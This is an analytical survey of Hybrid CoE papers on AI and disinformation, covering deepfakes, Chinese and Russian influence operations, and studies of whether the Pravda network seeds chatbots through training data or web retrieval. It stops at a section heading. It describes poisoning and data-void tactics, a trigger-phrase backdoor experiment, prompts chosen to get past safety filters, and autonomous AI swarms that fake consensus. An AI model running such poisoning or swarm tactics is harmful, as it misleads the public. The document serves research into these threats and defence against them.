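# Hybrid CoE's publications on AI-enabled disinformation and synthetic media

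## What Hybrid CoE is and what it has published on AI and disinformation

The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, or Hybrid CoE, is an international expert organisation in Helsinki. It advises and trains the governments of 35 EU and NATO countries on hostile activity short of open war, from cyberattacks and economic pressure to disinformation (false information spread deliberately to cause harm). Since 2020 it has published a handful of papers on how artificial intelligence changes disinformation. Some are exploratory and others are finished research, and people from outside the Centre wrote several of them.

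### The Centre

The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief proposed the Centre in April 2016, and the EU and NATO backed the idea that December. Nine states signed the founding memorandum on 11 April 2017: Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, France, Germany and the United States. Others joined almost every year after that, according to *Establishment*, Hybrid CoE's short history of itself. When Albania became the 36th participant in June 2024, Hybrid CoE announced that every EU and NATO country was taking part.

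That lasted less than two years. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 withdrew the United States from 66 international bodies and agreements, including Hybrid CoE. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the institutions "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", in a statement quoted by SC Media UK. In Hybrid CoE's reply, its director, Teija Tiilikainen, called the decision regrettable and said work would continue with the remaining states. The United States left in February, which is why the number of participants is 35 in recent documents and 36 in slightly older ones. Ukraine is not a participant but has had an "enhanced partnership" since the Russian invasion of 2022.

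Hybrid CoE is a small organisation, which puts its core budget at 5 million euros a year. Finland pays about half, and the participating states' fees cover the rest, an average of roughly 70,000 euros per state. A secretariat in Helsinki, partly staffed by officials on loan from their governments, runs a research team, a team that designs exercises, and three networks of practitioners. The networks cover hybrid influence, vulnerabilities and resilience, and strategy and defence. The Centre says they include more than 3,000 practitioners and experts from governments, the EU, NATO, companies and universities.

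All these people produce advice, training and contacts. In evidence to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, one of the Centre's specialists described the output as reports, conferences, seminars, workshops and tailored exercises. The specialist's examples on disinformation were a report on humour as a countermeasure and another on Ukraine's defences. The Centre has no operational or regulatory power, so it cannot order a social media company to remove a fake video or oblige a government to adopt its recommendations. Its Steering Board, on which the participating states sit, has powers only over the Centre itself, approving its budget, work programme, fees and new members.

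Hybrid CoE does not belong to NATO either, although its name can suggest that it does, because NATO accredits its own "centres of excellence", such as the one for cyber defence in Tallinn. The Polish defence outlet Defence24 describes the Helsinki body as a format that cooperates with NATO. The Centre serves both the EU and NATO, and calls itself the only actor that lets the two work and hold exercises together on hybrid threats. The EU's own institute for security studies, which is not a detached judge, credits the Centre and exchanges between EU and NATO intelligence services with helping countries reach a shared picture of such threats (EUISS, 2026).

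### Hybrid threats and the place of information in them

A hybrid threat is hostile activity that combines overt and covert, military and non-military means to weaken a target while staying below the threshold of open war. Hybrid CoE's *Hybrid threats as a concept* uses Russia's treatment of Ukraine before February 2022 as its example. Russia ran disinformation campaigns, launched cyberattacks on state institutions and infrastructure, applied diplomatic pressure, co-opted officials and business leaders, and sent forces into Crimea and eastern Ukraine without declaring it. Each of these did some damage alone, but Russia meant them to work together to bend Ukrainian decisions to its aims. Russia invaded when they failed to do so.

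The fullest statement of the idea is a conceptual model that the Centre developed between 2018 and 2020 with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *The Landscape of Hybrid Threats* (Giannopoulos, Smith and Theocharidou, 2021) describes the model's four elements: actors, tools, domains and phases. An actor, which may be a state or a group such as Hezbollah, combines tools to pursue an aim that it cannot reach by ordinary diplomacy or trade. Each tool creates or exploits a weakness in one or more of thirteen domains of national life: infrastructure, cyber, space, the economy, defence, culture, society, public administration, law, intelligence, diplomacy, politics and information. The damage may appear in a different domain from the activity that caused it.

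The phases describe how far an actor's activity has escalated. In the "priming" phase, the actor interferes quietly so that the target will later make harmful choices voluntarily. It then moves to destabilisation, using open or semi-open operations and campaigns, and finally to coercion, which can include warfare. An actor does not always reach coercion. It may move back and forth between priming and destabilisation for years, and may stop there if it has got what it wanted.

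Giannopoulos and colleagues call the use of information as a weapon arguably "the hallmark" of hybrid threats because it is cheap and deniable, carries little risk, allows trial and error, and can be contracted out. They list some forty tools with the domains that each may affect. "Disinformation campaigns and propaganda" may affect six domains (information, society, politics, cyber, culture and public administration), while weapons proliferation may affect only one. For example, a false story about a rigged vote count spreads in the information domain but damages the election authority and whoever won.

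However, a false story planted by a hostile state is not necessarily a hybrid threat. The model's editors adopt a maxim from one of their advisers, Tibor Toth: "hybrid is always a combination but not all combinations are hybrid". By that standard, a faked video is disinformation, and it becomes part of a hybrid threat when an actor coordinates it with other tools, such as a cyberattack or a diplomatic boycott, against the same target. People writing about AI can easily miss this distinction, because a striking fake tends to attract attention whether or not other tools were used with it.

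The model has limits that carry over to the AI papers. Its editors state that it is not a threat assessment and does not estimate whether or when any tool will be used, or with what effect. They tested it on three case studies, but the EU has classified these, so outside readers cannot check how well the model fitted. The model is also openly a Western concept, covering what authoritarian states and certain non-state groups do to democracies. The editors acknowledge that democracies also run influence operations, and that Russian and Chinese writers accuse the West of hybrid warfare, but they study neither at length. Readers can therefore expect the Centre's AI papers to focus on Russia and China and include little on Western governments' use of the same technology.

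Some scholars reject the label altogether. Giannopoulos and colleagues quote Mikael Wigell of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, who reports the complaint that "hybrid" is imprecise and conveys little that is new, and that joining it to "warfare" militarises ordinary politics. Their answer is that the concept is not supposed to explain strategy or measure capabilities. It describes tactics that multiply the force of a policy which is not working by itself. That seems a fair defence, though it concedes something too: a concept of this kind can organise evidence about AI, but it cannot supply any. The 2021 text in fact names "emerging and disruptive technologies" as a subject for further research, and the Centre's AI papers are part of that research. (In 2023 the two institutions added a second model, CORE, which Hybrid CoE presents as a practical tool for spotting hostile activity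 early and choosing responses to it.)

### Terms

The Centre's publications do not use terms consistently. The 2021 model defines disinformation narrowly, as false information made to look as if the victim had produced it, which most people would call black propaganda. The Centre's papers, written by different people over six years, have mostly used the broader sense given at the start, of deliberate and harmful falsehood.

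"Information manipulation" is stricter in one respect, since it requires a campaign. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, takes the definition from a 2018 French government study. It requires a coordinated campaign, information that is false or knowingly distorted, and a political intention to cause harm. A teenager who fakes a minister's voice for a joke meets only the second condition. A state that leaks an opponent's genuine e-mails before an election, without doctoring or distorting them, is also outside the definition. It is still running an influence operation, which is any organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does by spreading information, true or false. Some of the Centre's authors use the longer phrase "foreign information manipulation and interference", or FIMI, when the source is abroad.

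Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has produced or altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, audio recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, or a person who does not exist. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* uses the two terms as synonyms and excludes text from both. It is more useful to distinguish them, because an AI-written news article is also synthetic, and detecting it takes different methods from detecting a faked face.

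Generative AI systems make such content in response to an instruction, or prompt. The most important kind for text is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of writing and can itself write, translate and answer questions. Chatbots are based on LLMs. For AI in general, Hanhijärvi borrows a loose definition from a European Commission expert group, which covers any system that analyses its surroundings and acts with some autonomy towards a goal. This includes much more than generative AI, such as a program that only sorts social media users into target groups.

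### The publication series and their standing

Hybrid CoE publishes in several numbered series, and the series name gives a first indication of how far to rely on a text. Working Papers are medium-length accounts of work in progress, meant for developing and sharing ideas, and the Centre's description of the series does not mention peer review. The sixth Working Paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out of a horizon-scanning project on technologies useful in hybrid warfare, which selected 19 trends. AI was the first of these to get its own paper.

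A plain "Paper" is a finished analysis of one or more research questions, either conceptual or based on a case study with empirical data. Mazzucchi's *AI-based technologies in hybrid conflict* (Paper 14, 2022) explores how new tools could affect military influence operations. Hanhijärvi's Paper 29 examines how China and Russia have built AI into their strategies, national capabilities and actual operations, drawing on published sources and an expert workshop.

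Strategic Analyses are short pieces on timely questions for experts and non-experts, and may simply point out a trend or a gap in knowledge. Hybrid CoE's most recent publication on AI, *Artificial intelligence in hybrid threat operations* (2026), is a Strategic Analysis. Trend Reports, judging by *The future of cyberspace and hybrid threats*, cover a few developments in one field and where they might lead.

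The Centre holds its Research Reports to its highest standard. They are meant to be in-depth studies that present new findings and meet academic standards. Several deal with defences against disinformation, including three from 2024 and 2025. *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation* (Kalenský and Osadchuk, 2024) was a joint project with the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Bay's *Countering hybrid threats to elections* covers election law, infrastructure and the handling of disinformation; Hybrid CoE (2024) is the full edition of the same report. Hybrid CoE's *Countering disinformation in the Euro-Atlantic* surveys the participating states, the EU and NATO.

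| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Working Paper 6 | AI as an enabler of hybrid warfare |
| c. 2021 | Trend Report 6 | Three trends in cyberspace, one of them the disruptive use of AI |
| June 2022 | Mazzucchi, Paper 14 | AI-based technologies, deepfakes included, in influence operations |
| January 2024 | Kalenský and Osadchuk, Research Report 11 | Ukraine's defences against Russian disinformation |
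| March 2024 | Bay, Research Report 12 | Protection of elections against hybrid threats |
| October 2025 | Research Report 15 | Survey of counter-disinformation tools and policies |
| March 2026 | Hanhijärvi, Paper 29 | China's and Russia's use of AI in information manipulation |
| October 2026 | Strategic Analysis 36 | AI across hybrid threat operations |

None of the three Research Reports in the table is mainly about AI. The Centre's claims about AI come from its lighter formats and the two Papers, so they have not had to meet the standard it sets for its most thorough work. The claims may still be correct, but this is a reason to check the evidence for each one rather than rely on the Centre's reputation.

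Claims attributed to Hybrid CoE are usually those of an author it has published. According to the imprint of Paper 29, responsibility for the views in it rests with the author, and the 2021 model carries a notice that it expresses no policy position of the Commission or of Hybrid CoE. Many authors do not work for the Centre. Tinna Þuríður Sigurðardóttir of the Central Bank of Iceland and Martin Cvetko of NATO's cyber defence centre, for example, wrote Strategic Analysis 36. The Centre does choose what to publish, however, and it organised the September 2025 workshop from which Hanhijärvi drew part of the material for Paper 29.

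Hybrid CoE's own officials can sound calmer about AI threats than the literature usually does. In the Centre's *Elections play a key role in safeguarding democracy*, Martha Turnbull, who directs its network on hybrid influence, said that hostile actors had used deepfakes and other AI, along with vote buying and disinformation, against elections over the previous twelve months. In Turnbull's view, they had had "very little success" in changing outcomes in the Euro-Atlantic area. This is one official's judgement, given without a method, but it addresses effects, and a paper can accurately document what attackers are doing with AI without establishing whether it changes outcomes.

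The AI papers are part of a larger body of work on disinformation. In *Effective state practices against disinformation*, Jeangène Vilmer compares Sweden, Canada, the United Kingdom and France. Jeangène Vilmer was also the lead author of the French study from which Hanhijärvi took the definition of information manipulation. In *Deterring disinformation?*, Keršanskas credits Lithuania's mix of resilience-building and costs for the perpetrators with reducing the spread and impact of Russian disinformation. In *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards*, Newman tests DISARM, an open framework that gives analysts a common language for describing such campaigns. Outside its own publication series, the Centre worked with The Defence Horizon Journal (2024) on a special issue about cognitive warfare, drawn from an October 2023 symposium. Hybrid CoE says a later event in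 the same symposium series was about the AI-driven future of hybrid threats.

The Centre appears to have published no paper devoted to AI and disinformation between June 2022 and March 2026. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the early papers are forecasts from before the public had chatbots. Hanhijärvi, whose data collection ended in September 2025, could draw on almost three years of their use.

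## The early papers, 2020 to 2022: AI as an enabler and the arrival of deepfakes

Hybrid CoE's first paper on AI, Working Paper 6, contains little about disinformation. Ralph Thiele, a retired colonel who runs a consultancy in Germany, wrote it in March 2020 and focused mostly on surveillance, logistics, training and military planning. Overall, he presents AI as a catalyst that extends the reach of hybrid methods and improves their chances of success.

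On information, Thiele expects AI to make superior knowledge decisive, because whoever has it will be able to act on it faster and more precisely. Thiele also expects AI to let attackers mimic, influence and alter the behaviour of groups, but spends only one sentence on this and gives no example. Thiele credits Rick Meessen of the Dutch research organisation TNO with a more specific forecast, that manipulation may shift from the "front end" (messages and stories) to the "back end" (data, algorithms and networks). This was a good guess, judging by later evidence. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that language models will be trained on them.

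Hybrid CoE's Trend Report 6, published in April 2021, covers influence in more depth. Catharina Candolin of Finland's Defence Command compiled it from an expert meeting held in February 2020. Its main forecast is hyper-personalised influence targeting, in which AI sorts harvested personal data so that an attacker can tailor a message to each person. The evidence for this is thin. Russian forces in Ukraine had combined electronic warfare equipment, commercial drones and fake mobile towers to intimidate people, but none of these requires AI. The Chinese company Zhenhua Data had built a database of over 2.4 million names, which is evidence of data collection but not of persuasion.

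Candolin and the other contributors judged the deepfakes of the time mediocre and easy to spot, but thought highly realistic ones would probably be accessible soon. They also expected more disputes over whether a video or recording was genuine, which turned out to matter at least as much as access to realistic deepfakes.

### Influence as a chain

Paper 14, of June 2022, was the first of the Centre's AI papers to focus on influence operations. Mazzucchi, a research director at the French Navy's Centre for Strategic Studies, starts from military doctrine. Since the 1980s, armed forces have treated information as a chain of emitter, message, medium and receiver, and an operation succeeds only if all the links are consistent. An appeal to surrender fails if soldiers doubt that it comes from their president or never see it.

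In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition controlled most of this chain by embedding journalists in its units and supplying the mass media with images and text. Digital networks ended that control. In the 2006 Lebanon war, Hezbollah spread forged images and videos, particularly about its attack on an Israeli warship, to suggest that it could strike anywhere. Mazzucchi expects AI to give such groups more opportunities, because it can supply a false emitter, a false message and the appearance of a large audience.

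The technology behind most of these expectations is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and the generator's images, and estimates for each the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the two in turn, according to this formula:

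$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real photograph, $z$ the random numbers, $G(z)$ the fake made from them, and $D$ the discriminator's estimate. Adjusting the discriminator raises the total, by pushing its estimates towards 1 for photographs and 0 for fakes. Adjusting the generator lowers the total, by producing fakes that score closer to 1. In the ideal case the process ends when the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half, because it can no longer separate the two kinds. (Many face-swapping programs of the period in fact relied on a different design, the autoencoder, so Mazzucchi's equation of deepfakes with GANs is a simplification.)

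Mazzucchi distinguishes two uses of deepfakes. The first is to invent a person, because an operator who wants to enter a community needs an identity that its members trust and that does not expose the operator. The operator can train a model on data about the community to produce a persona with traits its members recognise, then use it to map who knows whom, join discussions or send phishing messages. The second is to fabricate statements by a real leader or commander, who then looks cruel, weak or dishonest. Mazzucchi concedes that this is an old trick, but forgers now had more raw material, because a president appears in so many recordings that they have plenty of angles and voice samples to work from.

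Mazzucchi sees more danger in "fictitious algorithmic projections", a term from a 2018 book by Berthier and Teboul for masses of false data, including fake people who talk to each other to give the impression of agreement. Social networks promote what looks popular, so a staged conversation among many accounts can push a message up the rankings, where real users find it and pass it on. This is a form of astroturfing, the use of false accounts to make support look spontaneous and widespread, with software replacing hired commenters.

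Digital influence operations hardly existed inside Afghanistan or sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s because people there relied on radio and television. Armed groups aimed their online material at Europe and the United States instead. Mazzucchi expected 5G networks and low-orbit satellites to change this by bringing high-quality video to new regions, where people would share it through Telegram, Signal and WhatsApp.

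Mazzucchi uses four possible bottlenecks from a 2020 study by Tim Hwang to judge who could use these technologies. Training data was plentiful for public figures, and much of the software was free. American export controls made hardware harder to get, though Mazzucchi expected Chinese chips and AI-capable smartphones to bring prices down. Expertise was the main hurdle, since even the richest companies were short of people who could build such systems, and armed groups might need a state's help. The hardware point looks overstated even for 2022. Mazzucchi's example of a restricted processor is the x86 family, which is in most ordinary PCs, and Hetzner and Kahn (2022) noted in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* that deepfake software ran on graphics cards that anyone could readily buy.

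### The false surrender of March 2022

The paper's one wartime case dates from 16 March 2022, three months before the paper was published. Hackers broke into the Ukrainian television channel Ukraine 24 and changed the news ticker during a live broadcast. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the text was a fake message from President Volodymyr Zelensky. It told Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons, and claimed that he had tried to take Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv.

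A one-minute video with a similar message appeared on the channel's hacked website. It showed Zelensky behind a podium, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The lip movements were passable, but viewers quickly noticed that the accent was wrong, according to Connecticut Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). The BBC's *Deepfake presidents used in Russia-Ukraine war* describes a head that was too large for the body and more pixelated, and a voice that was too deep. The video spread on Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte, then reached Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. One pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted a file whose metadata gave a creation time only two hours before the upload.

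Zelensky published a video of his own the same day, calling the messages a "childish provocation", and the station confirmed that it had been hacked. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake. Ukrainians ridiculed it, while some commenters in Russia speculated that Zelensky had posted it in desperation and then changed his mind.

Mazzucchi concludes that the video had hardly any impact on Ukrainians. This is probably right, but the conclusion is based on the ridicule the video drew and the speed of the rebuttal, not on any measurement of what soldiers or civilians believed. The video was also unusually easy to counter, because Ukrainian officials had warned for weeks that such a fake might come, its quality was poor, and the man it impersonated could answer at once. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told the BBC that it was "a best-case deepfake problem". He contrasted it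 with a case in Myanmar, where an online detector had labelled a genuine video of a politician's confession a deepfake, and nobody could settle whether the confession was real or forced. Mazzucchi also warns that even a middling fake could start riots where few people know about media forgery, but gives no example.

For Mazzucchi, the combination of a hack and a fake fits the Russian tradition of *maskirovka*, or military deception. The hack gave a weak message a credible source. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) observe in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* that this undermined the usual way to check a video, which is to look at where it comes from. The attribution to Russia is less secure, since Twomey and colleagues found no significant evidence of Russian government involvement and Russia has not claimed responsibility.

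Mazzucchi also treats deepfakes of Vladimir Putin as the other side's use of the same weapon. In early March, a Reddit user posted the best-known one, in which Putin announced peace, and openly called it fake. Many people took it as satire. Paper 14 calls the war the "first deepfake-supported conflict", with a question mark. That label therefore rests on one failed deception and some material that was hardly deceptive. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Monitoring judged at the time that old videos and doctored memes were still the most common and effective tactic.

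### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Mazzucchi was right that weaker actors would get cheap access to the technology, but wrong about what would continue to hold them back. According to Hetzner and Kahn, perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake in March 2022. Making one took well-chosen data, the right amount of training and a lot of manual editing. Since then, the developers of general-purpose models have done most of that work in advance.

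Many newer image and video generators use diffusion instead of GANs. Developers add noise to real images step by step and train a network to reverse the process. The trained model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by a written prompt, until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model of this type, came out in August 2022, two months after Paper 14. Its users could generate an image from a one-sentence prompt without training a model themselves.

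Text has also become cheap to produce. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks for Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which small open models on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has yet tested such models in a real coordinated campaign. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before fully automated operations, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility, access to platforms and judgement. Staffing may therefore remain a hurdle, but the scarce people are those who know the audience, whereas Mazzucchi worried about a shortage of people who could build the algorithms.

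Paper 14's description of faked consensus has aged better than the rest of the paper. In 2025, Schroeder and colleagues described much the same danger, which they called "synthetic consensus", produced by swarms of AI agents. They define these agents as ones that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, work with minimal human oversight and can operate across platforms. The variation makes them harder to detect, because detection generally relies on finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent.

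Paper 14 does not explain what would write these conversations. A GAN can generate a face for a fake person, but a thousand fake people who argue and agree with each other need a constant supply of plausible text. Mazzucchi mentions in passing that AI could help to compose messages for chosen audiences, but never mentions language models. OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could already write fluent paragraphs, two years earlier. This is the paper's largest omission, because language models make its most original forecast feasible.

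The 2026 study by Schroeder and colleagues finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running large influence operations. The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter also gives reason to doubt the snowball effect that Mazzucchi expected. In that operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The 2025 paper by Schroeder and colleagues attributes this partly to the limits of human-run operations, which AI may remove. That is plausible, but additional false accounts would not necessarily attract more real readers.

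Online reach has grown more slowly than Paper 14 suggested. Schroeder and colleagues report that 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74 per cent worldwide, and that radio was still the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. Low internet use offers less protection than it might seem to, because journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders are more likely to be online and can carry a false story into radio programmes and conversation, where listeners lose the clues that might have exposed it. Mazzucchi pictured video reaching a mass audience directly, but a small online audience would be enough to spread a false story.

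Video deepfakes of leaders have been less central in practice than they were in the paper. False video is common, but much of it impersonates news organisations. In a June 2026 campaign against Zelensky, the clips tended to be vertical and falsely attributed to a reputable media outlet, according to CP24 (2026). The Kyiv Independent has reported videos that copied its branding to announce nonexistent sanctions. Other falsehoods spread without video. DW reported that accounts that appeared to be bots, with names such as "Russian Army" and "China HD", spread rumours of Zelensky's death on X in mid-2026. The Russian operations examined in the Centre's 2026 papers still use deepfakes alongside these methods.

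Mazzucchi also gave little thought to how the fear of deepfakes would affect trust in genuine recordings. Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets in English, German and French from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Putin or Zelensky. Much of the misinformation they found came from people calling real footage fake, and some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. A search for the word "deepfake" misses people who believed a fake without suspecting it, so the study does not establish whether believing fakes was more common than doubting real footage. It documents the dispute over genuine video that Trend Report 6 had anticipated. States can exploit that doubt without making any synthetic media. When Zelensky filmed himself near the front-line town of Kupiansk in December 2025, the Russian state agency TASS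 circulated the claim that the recording was either old or a deepfake, according to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads fakes about Zelensky’s visit to Kupiansk*.

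## The 2026 papers: how China and Russia use AI, and how much it changes

By September 2025, when Hanhijärvi stopped collecting data for Paper 29, researchers no longer had to guess how propagandists might use AI, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all published accounts of uses they had detected. Hanhijärvi drew on these accounts, among other sources, to compare China and Russia. Five outside specialists, from bodies such as the German China institute MERICS and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, contributed at the workshop. The paper doesn't cover cyberattacks or electronic warfare. Hanhijärvi gives no rule for choosing cases, so the cases show what operators have done but not how common each practice is.

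### Ambitions and capabilities

In a 2017 plan, China's government aimed to catch up with the leading AI technologies by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Hanhijärvi puts Chinese chipmaking at least five years behind the American industry, but the best Chinese models only three to six months behind. The state can also draw on the user data that Chinese companies collect, and on a private sector that already leads in many technologies of persuasion. But censorship limits the data that developers can use.

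Researchers in the Chinese military have wanted to use AI to manipulate social media since at least 2018. They hoped it would write false content, detect users' moods in real time and run long-term astroturfing campaigns, though they worried about Western "biases" in the tools. In a newer Chinese concept, "algorithmic cognitive warfare", the aim is to influence individual users rather than flood a platform. This requires large amounts of precise data about each user.

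Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia's 2019 AI strategy is vague, mostly commercial, and leaves the work largely to state-controlled companies. Sanctions, a small electronics industry and a shortage of specialists hold these companies back. Sberbank and Yandex have built language models, yet Russian operators rely mainly on publicly available tools. Hanhijärvi thinks this hardly hinders them. Their strategy is to create confusion through constant experimentation, and other countries' models are good enough for that. A country's strength in AI is therefore a poor guide to how much AI-assisted disinformation it spreads, although it may affect what kind it spreads.

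### Four operations

Spamouflage is a Chinese network that has run thousands of fake accounts since 2017 under the guidance of the Ministry of Public Security. Its operators used AI-generated news anchors against Taiwanese officials and memes that falsely accused a Taiwanese presidential candidate of embezzlement. They also posed as American voters during the 2022 and 2024 elections, using generated portraits and invented personas. In these operations, AI made the visuals cheaper to produce, but the propaganda methods were ordinary.

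GoLaxy is a Chinese technology company close to the security services and the military. According to documents leaked from the company, its system combines data mining with generative AI to follow the mood of particular users, write messages for them and adapt to their replies. China has used it to monitor opinion and design operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. Hanhijärvi quotes a description of it as "a highly efficient propaganda engine" from an opinion article in The New York Times. The leaked documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy has built or hopes to sell, but weaker evidence of how well the product works. Hanhijärvi reports no figure for how many people GoLaxy's messages reached or persuaded.

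On the Russian side, CopyCop consists of hundreds of fake news websites. Hanhijärvi names John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive, as a key figure. The operators use generative AI to translate, plagiarise and rewrite articles from real news sites, and have credited them to invented journalists. Matryoshka mainly makes videos. Some have shown fake experts repeating Russian claims about Ukraine, and others have imitated real news organisations to reach Germans and Americans.

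In three of these four operations, AI does work that people used to do. Hanhijärvi therefore concludes that AI has so far been "only an addition" to Russia's toolkit and has not yet comprehensively transformed China's methods. The cases support this conclusion, but one of the arguments for it is weak. Hanhijärvi takes the continued use of older methods as a sign that AI's impact is limited, but an operator may keep using those methods and still gain a great deal from AI.

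### The Pravda network and the chatbots

The Pravda network appears to publish for AI language models rather than people, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". It runs more than 200 websites, some in minority languages such as Welsh and Irish. Riddle, citing the American Sunlight Project, a research group, puts the output at roughly three million articles a year, nearly all copied from Russian state media and pro-government blogs. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to figures in The Decoder.

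Hanhijärvi reports that the network infiltrated the training data of some of the most popular chatbots and so contaminated their content. The main source is NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025, it published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and reported that 33 per cent of the answers repeated false claims.

False text can get into a chatbot's answer by two routes, the first of which is training. A developer collects an enormous body of text, filters it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, until the model predicts that text well. Collection stops at a cutoff date. What the model has absorbed is spread across its weights, so developers can't simply find and delete it, and removing it may mean training the model again at great expense.

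The second route is retrieval. Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web, adding passages from the pages they find to the prompt, and writing a reply based on them, often with links. A false page can affect a reply within hours of going online, even though the model was never trained on it. The problem is also easier to deal with here, because the company running the chatbot can block the website.

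NewsGuard described the Pravda strategy as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes that passage under a headline about training data. Hanhijärvi also writes about training data, and adds that Wikipedia articles, notes on X and chatbots have all cited Pravda pages. But a link in a chatbot's answer normally means that the chatbot found the page by searching, so it is not evidence that the page was in the training data.

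DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closer to testing the training claim. It examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. In November 2024 the archive held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site. The chatbots NewsGuard tested a few months later can have learned very little from the site through Common Crawl, though AI companies may also collect pages themselves. A year later the archive held about 40,000 Pravda articles in English, still a tiny share of an archive that adds some two billion items with each monthly release.

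A model may not learn everything in the archive, so DFRLab gave the opening of known propaganda articles to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and checked whether it continued them word for word. Its continuation was almost exact for a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same method recovered nothing from a website of the Russian operation Doppelganger, although the archive contained nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab could not run a meaningful test on Pravda articles, because the network published most of them after the model's cutoff in December 2023.

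DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That goes further than its results, which show that propaganda can survive a developer's filters but that a large quantity of it may be filtered out. The Doppelganger result does not rule out an effect on the model, since a model that cannot recite an article might still have picked up its claims. DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but that experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, not to repeat a false story about Ukraine.

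The evidence on retrieval is better. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used the link to support a falsehood. Gemini did worst, supporting false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers.

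All but a few of the citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that reputable media had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which good sources are scarce, and find little support for deliberate grooming. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest with similar results, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's stories, including one that Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's network Truth Social.

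But grooming and data voids overlap more than the study's title suggests. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day, some on subjects nobody else covers, fills voids whether or not its operators intend to. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) presents voids as something adversaries can create as well as exploit. In its October 2026 test of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, about 70 per cent of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites.

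Differences in method help explain the gap between 5 per cent and 70 per cent. GDI deliberately picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and it counted contested claims as well as false ones. The earlier study included broad, widely debunked stories, which chatbots usually handle well. Neither result is an estimate of what an ordinary user will see, since that depends on how often people ask such questions, and AI companies have not published enough data to determine this.

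A case from the American midterm elections suggests that voids also occur on prominent subjects. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November, Jessica Brandt reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which she describes as linked to Russia. Because the video was so recent, the tools probably retrieved the falsehoods from the web rather than learning them in training, and there may be few good sources that contradict a false story when it is new. There is good evidence that Pravda's articles reach chatbot users through web search, mainly on questions with few good sources, but it remains unproved that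 they have contaminated training data.

### How many people the operations reached

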